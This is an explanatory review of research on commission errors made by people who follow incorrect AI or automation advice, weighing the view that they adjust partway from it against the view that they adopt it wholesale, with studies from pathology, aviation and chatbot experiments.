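# Errors made with incorrect AI advice: partial adjustment or wholesale adoption

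## The question and how answers are scored

People who work with automated decision aids sometimes give wrong answers because the aid was wrong. Psychologists and human-factors researchers have studied these errors since the 1990s, first in simulated cockpits and later in medicine and other fields where artificial intelligence (AI) now supplies advice. They have not settled how the errors come about. People may form their own judgment and adjust it partway toward the aid's output, or they may adopt the output entirely.

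Tumour cell estimates are convenient to study because each answer is a number. Before a laboratory tests a tumour sample for mutations, a pathologist judges what share of its cells are cancerous, since each test needs a minimum amount of tumour DNA. Counting the cells would take too long for routine work, so pathologists estimate by eye. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology staff estimate this share for 20 images on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, first alone and two weeks later with software that made substantial errors on about half of the images.

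In an invented example, 18 per cent of the cells on a slide are cancerous. A pathologist working alone makes an initial estimate of 20 per cent, sees the software's figure of 60 per cent, and then gives a final answer. A pathologist who stays at 20 declines the advice. A final answer strictly between 20 and 60, such as 36, is a partial adjustment, and a final answer of 60 is an adoption. Researchers need some tolerance around adoption, because a pathologist who thinks in steps of ten might adopt a figure of 62 by writing 60.

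Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 per cent as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing requires at least that share of tumour. Estimates of 36 and 60 are equally wrong by this rule. Either could lead the laboratory to test a sample with too little tumour, and the test might then miss a mutation.

The pathologist could reach those two answers in several ways. They may start from the software's figure and adjust it too little, or accept the figure without judging the slide. In *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) propose a two-stage process in which people first choose whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and only those who compromise then weigh the two numbers against each other.

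### Commission errors

The vocabulary for these mistakes comes largely from research on aviation. In 1996 Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias, a tendency to rely on an aid's output instead of thoroughly checking all the available information. Their research distinguishes two kinds of error. A commission error is a wrong answer that a person gives because they followed an aid's incorrect output, and an omission error is a failure to notice a problem that the aid did not flag. A pathologist makes a commission error by reporting 60 because the software showed 60, and an omission error by overlooking a tumour that the software failed to mark. Only commission errors involve a wrong output that the person's answer can be close to or far from.

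Definitions differ in how much they explain the error. Skitka, in *Automation*, the final report to NASA on her work with Mosier, describes people following an automated directive either instead of checking it or despite contrary indications from other sources. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, refer more simply to operators who follow a recommendation "even though it is wrong". The simpler wording leaves the cause open, which is an advantage when the cause is in dispute.

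In Skitka's first study, 80 students flew simulated flights on a computer, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half also had an aid that displayed instructions to press particular buttons. The students knew that the gauges and the map were always accurate and that the aid was not. On six of 100 events, the aid's instruction was designed to contradict the gauges or the map, and Skitka counted a commission error whenever a student's response matched the instruction. Students with the aid averaged 3.92 errors out of six, and 23.1 per cent of them made all six.

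That is a high rate for people who had an infallible source in front of them. Reading the instruments was not hard, since students without the aid handled 97 per cent of the events on which the aid displayed no message to the others. But a person either presses a button or does not, so this score cannot record an intermediate answer like 36. Skitka also had no initial answer from each student to compare with the final one, and no unaided rate of commission errors to compare with the 3.92, because students without the aid had no advice to follow.

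### What the two designs record

Whether an experiment can detect movement towards the advice depends on when people first see it. In a judgment-first design, people answer, see the advice, and may then revise their answer. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor system, and researchers on AI advice use it too. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for instance, participants made a yes-or-no prediction about a person from a profile, saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and then predicted again. In an advice-first design, people see the advice before answering. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls these two designs human-first and AI-first.

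The judgment-first design records two answers for every item, so a researcher can see who changed their answer, in which direction and by how much. With yes-or-no answers, the researcher can also identify harmful switches, in which a person gives up a correct initial answer for the aid's incorrect one. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance in almost the same way, and defines correct self-reliance as keeping the correct answer against wrong advice. It treats cases where the initial answer and the advice agree as uninformative, because the person may have relied on the AI or simply held the same opinion.

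A judgment-first experiment makes everyone form a judgment, so it cannot detect pathologists who, left to themselves, would copy the software's figure without making their own estimate. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explicitly assumes that people can make their own predictions and that they consult the AI's recommendation before deciding. This excludes people who completely neglect their own predictions, and the paper adds that reliance is difficult to conceive of without such an assumption. The assumption is sensible for measuring how well people combine two sources of information, but not for finding out whether they form a judgment at all, because it assumes that they do.

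Answering before seeing advice may also change how people use it. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered experiments in which participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person. In the last experiment, one condition showed the AI's verdict alongside the faces, and the other showed it only after participants had decided, and only if it disagreed with them. Participants were less likely to follow advice that contradicted a decision they had already made. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce reliance on wrong output but increase neglect of correct output. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. The AI was right on 92.5 per cent of the face pairs, so the finding is only partly about wrong advice.

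Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked people to estimate the calories in foods using other people's opinions. They argue that a person's own opinion is a main obstacle to using those opinions well, and recommend suspending it. This advice suits people whose advisers are good on average, but someone with a wrong adviser would presumably do better to keep their own opinion. That is a reason to suspect that experiments in which people give their own judgment before seeing advice understate how much wrong output influences people who see it straight away.

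Advice-first experiments avoid this problem and are often closer to real work, where the software's result may already be on the screen when the user opens the case. Requiring a first answer interrupts that work. *Who Goes First?* (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists using AI under two workflows, one of which withheld the AI's findings until they had made a provisional decision. It suggests that AI findings may help most when they disrupt the user's thinking least.

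An advice-first experiment does not record the answer a person would have given without the advice. If a pathologist reports 60 for the slide, a researcher cannot tell whether he or she would have reported 60 anyway, moved up from 20, or copied the software's figure. A comparison group without the aid partly makes up for this by providing the error rate on that slide and the spread of wrong answers. The researcher can then test whether wrong answers are closer to the software's figure among people who saw it. This comparison describes groups and cannot show how any one person arrived at an answer.

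The pathology experiment falls between the two designs. Rosbach and colleagues have an unaided estimate for every person and image, but each person made it two weeks before judging the same image again with the software's figure displayed. Estimates by eye vary, so some of the change between sessions would have occurred without any software.

### Weight on advice

Where there are two numerical answers, researchers usually express the movement between them as a share of the distance that the person could have covered:

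weight on advice = (final answer − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Himmelstein and Budescu illustrate the weight of advice with an initial estimate of 150, advice of 163 and a final answer of 155. The person moved 5 of the 13 units between the initial estimate and the advice, so the weight is 5/13, or 0.38. A weight of 0 means the final answer equals the initial estimate, and a weight of 1 means it equals the advice.

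For the invented slide, the initial estimate is 20 and the software's figure is 60, so the distance between them is 40 points. Some possible final answers score as follows.

| Final answer | Weight on advice | Movement | By the 25 per cent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −0.20 | away from the advice | correct |
| 20 | 0 | none (declining) | correct |
| 24 | 0.10 | partial adjustment | correct |
| 36 | 0.40 | partial adjustment | wrong |
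| 60 | 1 | adoption | wrong |
| 70 | 1.25 | past the advice | wrong |

Error counts are a poor guide to how far people moved. The pathologists in the rows for 24 and 36 both moved toward the software's answer, but only one crossed the line and entered the error count. The count also treats the rows for 36 and 60 as the same event, even though those pathologists moved different distances.

A negative weight means the person moved away from the advice. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as a sign of distrust, for example when the person thinks the adviser is biased. A weight above 1 means the person moved past the advice, perhaps because they took the software's high figure as a hint that the true share is even higher. Many researchers reset negative weights to 0 and weights above 1 to 1 before averaging, which can distort the result.

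If the software had also shown 20, the denominator would be zero and the weight undefined. This matters when studying errors. A pathologist might wrongly judge the slide at 60 unaided, see 60 from the software, and report 60. The final answer is wrong and matches the software's, but there is no change to measure and no good reason to call it a commission error, because the pathologist was already wrong. The software may still have done harm by removing a reason to look again, but the formula does not measure that harm.

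The formula does not include the true value, so a weight of 0.38 would be the same whether 163 was exactly right or badly wrong. The average weight from a study with advice of mixed quality therefore describes how people use advice in general. It shows how they respond to wrong advice only if the researchers separate out the items on which the advice was wrong. Moving towards advice is not a mistake in itself, and it usually improves the answer when the adviser is competent.

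The other limit is that the weight does not show how a person reached the final answer. Rearranging the formula expresses any final answer as a weighted average of the two earlier numbers, even one the person copied or guessed, so it is no evidence that anybody averaged them. For example, 155 is 163 × 0.385 plus 150 × 0.615. Group means are even weaker evidence. An average weight of 0.4 among ten pathologists could come from all ten reporting 36, or from four reporting 60 and six keeping their initial 20. The second pattern is a real possibility, since Himmelstein and Budescu find that weights cluster at 0 and at 1 as well as in between.

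### One wrong answer, several causes

Even a perfectly recorded final answer does not show how the person reached it. A pathologist who reports 36 may have started at 20 and moved up towards the software's 60, or started at 60, noticed that the slide did not look like that, and corrected downwards without going far enough. The weight is 0.4 in both cases. An answer of 60 might come from someone who never examined the tissue, or from someone who examined it, thought 20, and decided that the software was probably more accurate.

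Skitka considers two explanations for commission errors, that people seek no other information before acting or that they notice contrary information but discount it. Manzey and colleagues find signs of both and add a third possibility, that people look at the contrary information without taking it in.

These causes call for different remedies. Someone who never looked at the slide needs a reason and the time to look, while someone who looked and then deferred needs to know when the software is unreliable, and a reminder to check would change little. Skitka tried both sorts of remedy in a second study, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, and again with six wrong instructions from the aid. Neither adding the word "Verify" to every instruction nor adding a second crew member changed the number of commission errors. Training that told students they must verify brought no reliable reduction.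 Training that explained the two kinds of error and how to prevent them reduced commission errors to an average of 2.59, against 3.84 after ordinary training. Students would have pressed the same buttons whether they ignored the word "Verify" or checked the gauges and followed the aid anyway.

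## The view that people adjust too little from the advice

Research on anchoring examines how a number or answer seen beforehand pulls a later judgment toward it. In this view, a pathologist who sees the software's 60 and reports 36 did judge the slide, but stopped too soon when adjusting down from 60.

### Anchoring and effortful adjustment

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made anchoring famous in 1974. In their best-known experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65, although the wheel was plainly irrelevant to the question. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from the number in front of them and adjust it, usually by too little.

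Later researchers could reproduce the effect more easily than they could find evidence of adjustment, and by 2001 many doubted that people adjust at all. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), Epley and Gilovich called this conclusion premature. When participants described their reasoning, they mentioned adjusting only from numbers they had thought of themselves. For example, an American asked when George Washington became president might start from 1776, know that this is too early, and move to a later year. In *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), Epley and Gilovich compared the estimates of people who started from different values, both with each other and with the correct answers, and found that adjustments from self-generated numbers tended to be too small.

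Epley and Gilovich (2006), in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, attribute insufficient adjustment to people stopping as soon as they reach a plausible value. Simmons and colleagues (2010) describe a loop in which a person checks whether the current estimate is good enough and, if it isn't, moves further from the anchor and checks again. Most people find a wide range of values plausible and have little motivation to keep refining, so they settle on a value at the end of the range nearest the anchor.

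In *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, Simmons and colleagues argue that people adjust from numbers supplied by others as well as from numbers they think of themselves, and that the two kinds of anchor are not fundamentally different. If so, the theory also covers an AI's output. Adjustment from a supplied number is harder to detect because people may not know whether the truth lies above or below it, so some adjust up, others adjust down, and their adjustments cancel out in the average. A pathologist with the slide in view usually knows whether the AI's number is too high or too low, so the theory should suit AI advice better than it suits a random number from a wheel of fortune.

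### What the view predicts

Suppose the pathologist would accept anything from 10 to 35 per cent for the slide, and would say 20 when working alone. Starting from the software's 60, they reject 50, then 40, and stop at 35. The weight on advice is 15/40, or 0.375, and the answer is wrong by the 25 per cent rule. The theory thus explains how someone who examined the slide and rejected the software's figure can still make a commission error.

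If the software had shown 90, the pathologist should still stop near 35, and the weight on advice would drop to 15/70, or 0.21. If it had shown 30, which the pathologist already finds plausible, they would have no reason to adjust and would report 30. That answer counts as an adoption even though the pathologist made their own judgment of the slide. The theory therefore allows answers equal to the advice if the person finds the advice believable. Other wrong answers should lie between the person's own judgment and the advice.

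Time pressure should leave answers nearer the advice, because a hurried person makes fewer adjustments away from it. This prediction helps identify the starting point, since someone who started from their own estimate and moved too little towards the advice would also end up between the two numbers, but hurrying would leave them nearer their own estimate.

The evidence that effort determines where people stop adjusting is weaker than the evidence for anchoring itself. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts to replicate the 2006 work. One failed, finding evidence against the claim that warning people about the bias changes how far they adjust from their own anchors. The other, by Röseler and colleagues in 2024, had mixed results. Anchoring was robust, but according to the title of their paper, cognitive load, meaning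 a competing demand on attention, does not moderate it. Cognitive load differs from a time limit, but under the theory both leave people less capacity to adjust.

People may also stop adjusting early because a larger adjustment would feel extreme, regardless of the effort involved. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) reports seven studies with 5,279 participants that seem to show this. In one study, participants were less likely to move at least 6 units when the largest permitted move was 6 than when it was 15. If this is why pathologists stop early, giving them more time would presumably do little.

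### Time limits and wrong predictions

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested the prediction about time using AI advice. They asked 47 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. Participants saw ten facts about each student, such as weekly study time and past failures, together with the AI's prediction. In 15 training cases the AI was right about 85 per cent of the time, and the researchers told participants so. In the 36 test cases it was right only 58.3 per cent of the time, partly because the researchers had reversed eight correct predictions. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case, in randomly ordered blocks of nine, and could not move on early.

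A pass-or-fail answer cannot fall partway between two positions, so Rastogi and colleagues measured anchoring by how often people agreed with the AI. They justify this with a model of how people combine evidence:

odds of judging "pass" = (student's record)^α × (AI's prediction)^β × (prior expectation)^γ

Each ratio in brackets shows how strongly that source favours a pass over a fail. When all three exponents equal 1, the person combines the sources as probability theory requires. Anchoring on the AI means β is greater than 1. Suppose the record favours a pass by 3 to 1, the AI's prediction favours a fail by 2 to 1, and the person has no prior expectation. With β at 1, the odds of a pass are 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, and the person says "pass". With β at 2, they are 3 × 1/4 = 0.75, and the person follows the AI and says "fail".

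The equation doesn't represent where a person starts or when they stop adjusting. A high β means that the AI's prediction counted for too much, whether the person adjusted from it, averaged it with other evidence or just trusted it. Agreement rates can therefore show whether time limits make people rely more on the AI, as the theory predicts, but they don't show the process of adjustment.

Participants disagreed with the AI far more often on the eight reversed predictions than on the rest, even with only 10 seconds. Rosbach and colleagues summarise the effect of time in line with the theory, saying that tighter limits reduced people's ability to move away from the AI's prediction. They also cite a study of consumers' price judgments in which time pressure had no significant effect on anchoring. The advice in the student experiment was certainly wrong on the reversed cases, but each participant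 saw only two of them at each time limit, which gives 94 answers per limit across the sample.

The other 28 cases show a limit of the theory. The AI made seven errors on them that the researchers had not introduced, yet participants disagreed with it on only about one case in ten. Even if every disagreement fell on those seven cases, participants accepted more than half of these errors. Rastogi and colleagues infer that participants knew no more than the AI about these students. People can correct an error only if it looks implausible to them, and extra time does not give them the knowledge they lack.

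### The pathology experiment

The experiment by Rosbach and colleagues tests the theory on a graded scale with trained staff. Of the 31 people who finished the unaided round, 28 returned for the aided one, and 15 of those had more than 15 years of experience. The 20 images came from three public collections. The software located and classified cells and calculated the tumour percentage from them. The researchers had trained it on one collection of breast cancer images, and they attribute its errors to differences between the collections. They used a working system instead of invented predictions so that participants would face realistic mistakes. In the aided round, the screen showed the software's figure, the cells it had detected and some example images. Half of the images in each round had a 10-second countdown.

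To estimate the pull of the software, the researchers fitted a regression to all 560 aided estimates:

aided estimate = constant + b₁ × unaided estimate + b₂ × software's figure

They added a term for each person, because some people consistently estimate high or low. The coefficient b₂ serves as the weight on advice. They then fitted the same equation to subsets of the estimates.

| Aided estimates | Number | Weight on own unaided estimate | Weight on software's figure |
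|---|---|---|---|
| All | 560 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Without countdown | 280 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| With countdown | 280 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Software nearer the truth than the person | 297 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Software further from the truth than the person | 234 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Among people with the same unaided estimate, a software figure 10 points higher went with an aided estimate 4.4 points higher. For the invented slide, with an unaided estimate of 20 and a software figure of 60, the weights give an answer of about 37 if the constant is left out. The theory predicts this kind of intermediate answer, and it also predicts that hurry increases the weight on the software figure, as happened under the countdown. The researchers also found that more experienced staff relied less on the software. Experience might narrow the range of values a person finds plausible, so that they adjust further, but it is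 equally possible that experienced staff trust themselves more.

The advice was of mixed quality. The last row of the table comes closest to isolating wrong advice, but it depends on how the software's error compares with the person's. Software that missed by 5 points falls in that row if the person missed by 3, while software that missed by 20 falls in the row above if the person missed by 30. Overall the software helped, reducing the average error from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Moving towards the software was therefore often sensible, and whether a weight of 0.44 counts as bias is a separate question.

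### What a second look can do without advice

Nobody in the pathology experiment repeated the task without the software, so the regression cannot separate the software's influence from ordinary variation between the two rounds, which could be large enough to matter.

Imagine that nobody ever sees the software's figure. The true tumour share varies across slides with a standard deviation of 25 points. The software and the pathologist's first look each miss the truth by random errors with a standard deviation of 10, and the second look makes a fresh random error of its own. A regression that predicts the second look from the other two numbers weights each according to its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors:

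weight on software = (1/10²) / (1/10² + 1/10² + 1/25²) = 0.46

The first look also has a weight of 0.46. These weights are close to the 0.44 and 0.55 in the experiment, even though the software influenced no one in this imaginary case. Its figure predicts the second look only because both tend to be near the truth.

Real pathologists repeat some of their errors. Someone who overestimates crowded slides will probably do so both times. The more of the error that repeats, the less weight the regression gives to software they have not seen, and if pathologists repeated their errors exactly, that weight would be zero. Only a second unaided round could show how much of their error Rosbach and colleagues' participants repeat.

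Sorting the estimates by whether the pathologist or the software was nearer the truth makes the problem worse, because it selects pathologists partly for their luck. Those whose first estimate was far off will usually do better on a second look, with or without help, an effect called regression to the mean. When the software's figure is close to the truth, this improvement looks like movement towards the software. In the imaginary case, the weight on the unseen software is 0.78 where it was nearer the truth than the first look and 0.17 where it was further away. The experiment found 0.74 and 0.30. The gap between the experiment's figures is therefore weak evidence that pathologists recognised poor advice and discounted it, and 0.30 is an uncertain measure of how much wrong advice influenced them.

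Time pressure raises a similar difficulty. Unaided estimates were about 13 per cent less accurate under the countdown. If people hurried through the same images in both rounds, as the design suggests, then the regression for the countdown condition used less accurate first estimates and would have given them less weight anyway. In the imaginary case, making the first look 13 per cent less precise raises the weight on the unseen software from 0.46 to 0.51. The observed weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48.

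The researchers also measure reliance by dividing the distance between the unaided and aided estimates by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance to the software's figure. This measure averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. But it ignores direction, as the researchers acknowledge. A pathologist who goes from 20 down to 12 when the software's figure is 60 scores 8/56, or 0.14, despite moving away from that figure. If the software's figure had also been 20, any change would score exactly 0.5. Random variation therefore pushes the average towards the middle of the scale, where both averages lie.

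Some of the software's apparent influence is probably still real. Estimates were more accurate with the software than without it in both conditions, and the improvement was larger under the countdown, where people had more to gain from the software. Practice may explain part of that improvement. There were 19 harmful switches in each condition.

### Revisions made in one sitting

Experiments that collect both answers in one session largely avoid the problem of the two-week gap. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products. Each participant then saw an AI-generated allocation next to their own and chose again. Participants received at random either an aggressive recommendation, with 30 per cent of the balance in one of the two riskiest products, or a conservative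 one, with 5 per cent in that product.

Because people were randomly assigned to the two groups, those who changed their portfolios merely because they reconsidered would have done so in both. The groups' final portfolios differed by about 37 per cent of the difference between the recommendations, a difference due to the advice itself.

Of all participants, 81 per cent revised their allocation, and 95 per cent of those who revised moved towards the recommendation. Choi and colleagues calculated a weight on advice by measuring how far each revision went along the straight line from the person's first portfolio to the recommended one. The mean was 0.51 among those who revised, and 0.41 when those who did not revise counted as zero. People also made changes that the AI had not suggested, so most of the final eleven-part portfolios did not lie on that line, and even one with a weight of 0.5 could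 differ a good deal from an even mix of the first portfolio and the recommendation.

The task in this experiment had no uniquely correct answer, so the advice was not wrong and moving towards it was not a commission error. The participants' movement shows that AI advice can shift people partway, but not that they started from the AI's allocation. They had already built a portfolio, which remained on the screen, and the natural reading is that they began there and moved too little towards the recommendation. The theory holds that the pathologist does the reverse, starting from the AI's advice and moving too little away from it.

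*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) reports an online game using numerical forecasts, which have correct answers. The 69 participants played city managers who forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. They made an initial forecast, saw advice, and forecast again. The advice was labelled as coming from an enterprise AI (the city's own decision-support system), a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The researchers had set every recommendation beforehand, so no AI system was producing forecasts.

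With one adviser, participants put a fitted weight of 0.65 on advice from the enterprise AI and 0.55 on advice from either the personal AI or the human expert. When both AIs gave advice, participants still put 0.35 on their own forecast, with 0.37 on the enterprise AI and 0.28 on the personal AI. As in the pension experiment, these averages may combine people who adopted the advice with people who ignored it.

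When Liu and Sinchaisri instead averaged each person's ratios, they got weights of only 0.38 to 0.44 for the three single advisers. The fitted weights are higher because they give more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the initial forecast. People seem to have moved a larger share of the way toward the advice when the gap was large. The theory of effortful adjustment predicts that someone who starts from the advice will instead give it less weight as it becomes more extreme. The evidence is ambiguous, because participants with distant initial forecasts may also have been the least sure of themselves, and an unsure person finds a wider range of values plausible.

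The advice was mostly helpful. In the first block of rounds, which supplied these weights, the average error fell from 69.4 to 45.6 after participants saw it, and the researchers did not estimate separate weights for the rounds with poor advice. They did supply deliberately wrong advice in a later block. In some rounds, they placed the enterprise AI's recommendation as far from the true outcome as the personal AI's, but on the opposite side. If the outcome was 500 and the personal AI recommended 560, the enterprise AI recommended 440. Averaging the two would have given the exact answer, but participants missed by 24.9 on average, against 30.3 in comparable rounds with ordinary advice. That difference was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Because the two errors offset each other, these rounds cannot show how far a single wrong recommendation would move someone who had no other.

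## The view that people take over the advice outright

In Mosier and Skitka's account of automation bias, people use the aid's output as a shortcut in place of looking for information and weighing it. People who make a commission error therefore need not have judged the case for themselves. A pathologist who works this way reports 60 because the software shows 60, without first making an estimate of 20 and adjusting it.

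### A shortcut in place of a search

Mosier and Skitka attribute the shortcut to a general preference for the option that takes the least thought. A cockpit aid offers such an option because it displays a conclusion, while the gauges display only readings. Crews also come to expect the aid to point out anything important.

If the software shows 90 for the invented slide instead of 60, a pathologist who adjusts from the software's figure until it looks plausible still stops near 35. One who adopts the figure reports 90 instead of 60. The true share is 18 per cent, so this pathologist's error grows from 42 points to 72, as does the software's. The pathologist's weight on advice is 1 in both cases, and it would also be 1 for a colleague who would have said 40 working alone. If replacement explains commission errors, wrong answers should match the aid's output, and people should do little checking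 before answering.

Matching answers do not show that the advice replaced a person's own judgment, since a pathologist who examined the tissue and then deferred to the software would also report 60. Whether people checked the advice is therefore more informative than whether their answers matched it.

The flight simulations in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) are consistent with the view that people take over advice outright, but don't prove it. Students with a highly but not perfectly reliable aid did worse than students without one. Both groups had the same accurate instruments, so the aid should have done little harm if students had treated it as one more source to compare with the gauges. But students would also have done worse if they had read the gauges and given the aid too much weight.

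It is also unclear whether people decide to skip the search or fail to make it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argue that automation bias depends on attention as well as on decision shortcuts. A pilot busy watching other things may not check a gauge, without ever deciding that the aid makes checking unnecessary. Parasuraman and Manzey find automation bias in experts as well as novices.

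### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, apply a version of this account to AI chatbots. They call adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender" and distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people deliberately hand over part of a task but keep thinking, as with a calculator. Psychologists often divide reasoning into fast intuition and slow deliberation. Shaw and Nave add AI as a third system and argue that its fluent, confident answers can pre-empt the other two.

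Their three preregistered experiments, with 1,372 participants, used seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the test's best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05.

Participants typed their answers freely, and most could open a chat window with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) beside each problem. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one at random, each with a short explanation. Participants were free to leave the chat closed or ignore its answer. They gave no initial answer, so the design is advice-first.

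In the first experiment, 121 people worked without a chatbot and 238 had one available.

| First experiment | Opened the chat | Followed it, if they opened it | Correct answers, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | – | 45.8% |
| Chatbot correct | 54.4% | 92.7% | 71.0% |
| Chatbot wrong | 52.8% | 79.8% | 31.5% |

The figure of 79.8 per cent leaves out cases in which participants did not open the chat. Participants opened it in 52.8 per cent of the cases in which it was wrong, so they followed it in about 42 per cent of those cases. Shaw and Nave's main result, pooled across the experiments, has the same restriction. When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73.2 per cent of the time. They rejected it and answered correctly 19.7 per cent of the time, and rejected it but answered wrongly 7.1 per cent.

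Shaw and Nave count the 73.2 per cent as surrender and the 19.7 per cent as offloading. They infer both from the answers alone, without a record of how people reached them. Someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing therefore counts as having surrendered, although Shaw and Nave's theory includes a route in which people verify an answer before adopting it.

People with a chatbot were 77.0 per cent confident on average, against 65.3 per cent without one, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Their confidence did not fall significantly as they saw more wrong answers. They evidently missed many of the errors, but they could have done so either by checking badly or by not checking at all.

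### Whose mistake is it?

The chatbot's wrong answer was also the mistake that people tend to make unaided. A participant who thinks of 10 cents, sees the chatbot give the same answer and types it counts as surrendering, even though the answer didn't come from the chatbot. According to *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, a researcher's blog post, a 2023 paper by Meyer and Frederick covers 59 studies with more than 73,000 participants, who found the answer of 10 cents highly attractive.

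The first experiment limits how much this matters. People without a chatbot gave wrong answers 54.2 per cent of the time, so they gave the tempting answer at most that often. People who opened the chat and saw the tempting answer gave it 79.8 per cent of the time. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the chatbot raised the share of tempting answers by at least 25.6 percentage points among people who opened the chat, and so accounts for at least 32 of every 100 answers that matched its advice.

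The fall in accuracy gives nearly the same figure. Correct answers dropped by 14.3 points across all cases in which the chatbot was wrong. If the whole drop came from the 52.8 per cent of those cases in which people opened the chat, accuracy fell by 27 points when they did. The chatbot therefore did harm, but as many as two in three of the answers that matched the chatbot's may be mistakes that participants would have made alone.

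The estimate depends on the two groups being alike, but participants chose when to open the chat. Someone with no idea how to solve a problem has more reason to open it than someone who has already solved it. If that were the main reason people opened the chat, those who rarely did so should have been much better at the problems than average. In the second and third experiments, every participant also had one problem without a chatbot. In the second experiment, which had no time limit, people who used the chatbot at most once got 51.5 per cent of problems right, against 46.9 per cent on the problems without a chatbot. In the third, which had no rewards, the figures were 44.7 and 42.4 per cent.

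These gaps are small, so the people who consulted the chatbot were probably not much worse at the problems than the others. But because the comparison is between people, it cannot rule out that individuals opened the chat only for the problems they found hard.

Across the experiments, participants who opened the chat were more likely to reject a wrong answer if they had scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test, and more likely to accept it if they trusted AI more. The link with reasoning suggests that some participants compared the chatbot's answer with their own, and so had not entirely given up judging the problem.

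The problems leave little room for partial adjustment. Participants could type any number, but a person who works out that the ball costs 5 cents and then sees the chatbot answer 10 cents has no reason to write 7. At most 7.1 per cent of answers in the pooled results could be compromises, because the rest were either correct or matched the chatbot's. Almost any theory would predict all-or-nothing answers to such problems. Tumour shares and radiologists' ratings of mammograms allow intermediate answers, so they are a harder test of replacement.

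### Hurry, money and feedback

If people adopt advice to save effort, a time limit should make them do it more often. In the second experiment, 228 participants had 30 seconds per problem and 257 had as long as they liked. Participants with the time limit opened the chat slightly less often, in 49.9 per cent of cases compared with 53.9 per cent. When they opened it and its advice was wrong, they followed the advice 72.3 per cent of the time, compared with 74.6 per cent for the others.

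The pooled analysis looks more favourable to the account. In it, the countdown reduced correct rejections of the chatbot's wrong answers by about 12 points, to 6.2 per cent, and raised rejections that ended in another wrong answer to 13.8 per cent. That leaves about 80 per cent for adoption, but the figure from the experiment itself was 72.3 per cent. Shaw and Nave also counted a failure to answer in time as a wrong answer, so some of the extra failed rejections may be people who ran out of time. It is uncertain whether the countdown made people adopt advice more often, though it clearly made them worse at the problems, lowering accuracy by 13.5 points without a chatbot and by 11.3 points when the chatbot was wrong.

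The third experiment tested whether people adopt the chatbot's advice less often when they are paid for accuracy. Of 450 participants recruited online, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent among participants without rewards or feedback. When the chatbot was wrong, they answered correctly 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 30.7 per cent for the other group.

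Without a chatbot, rewards and feedback raised accuracy from 42.4 to 64.2 per cent, a larger gain than when the chatbot was wrong. A wrong chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by 18.7 points with rewards and feedback and by 11.7 points without them. Both gaps are rough because each participant had only one problem without a chatbot, but neither suggests that motivated people escaped the chatbot's influence.

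Shaw and Nave interpret the extra rejections as a return to deliberation. Participants may instead have learned from the feedback that the chatbot was often wrong, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of the money. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that feedback matters. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for a predetermined answer before answering those five again. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, assistants with a record of being wrong persuaded them 21 per cent of the time and reliable ones 67 per cent. Without feedback, the assistants with a record of being wrong persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the reliable ones 38 per cent.

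Everyone in this judgment-first design had committed to an answer before the conversation, so the AI was not simply giving answers to people who had none. In two of the four experiments, though, Jones and colleagues measured reliance on one of the questions the participant had been least confident about. A person may easily give up an answer that was barely more than a guess.

### People with no answer of their own

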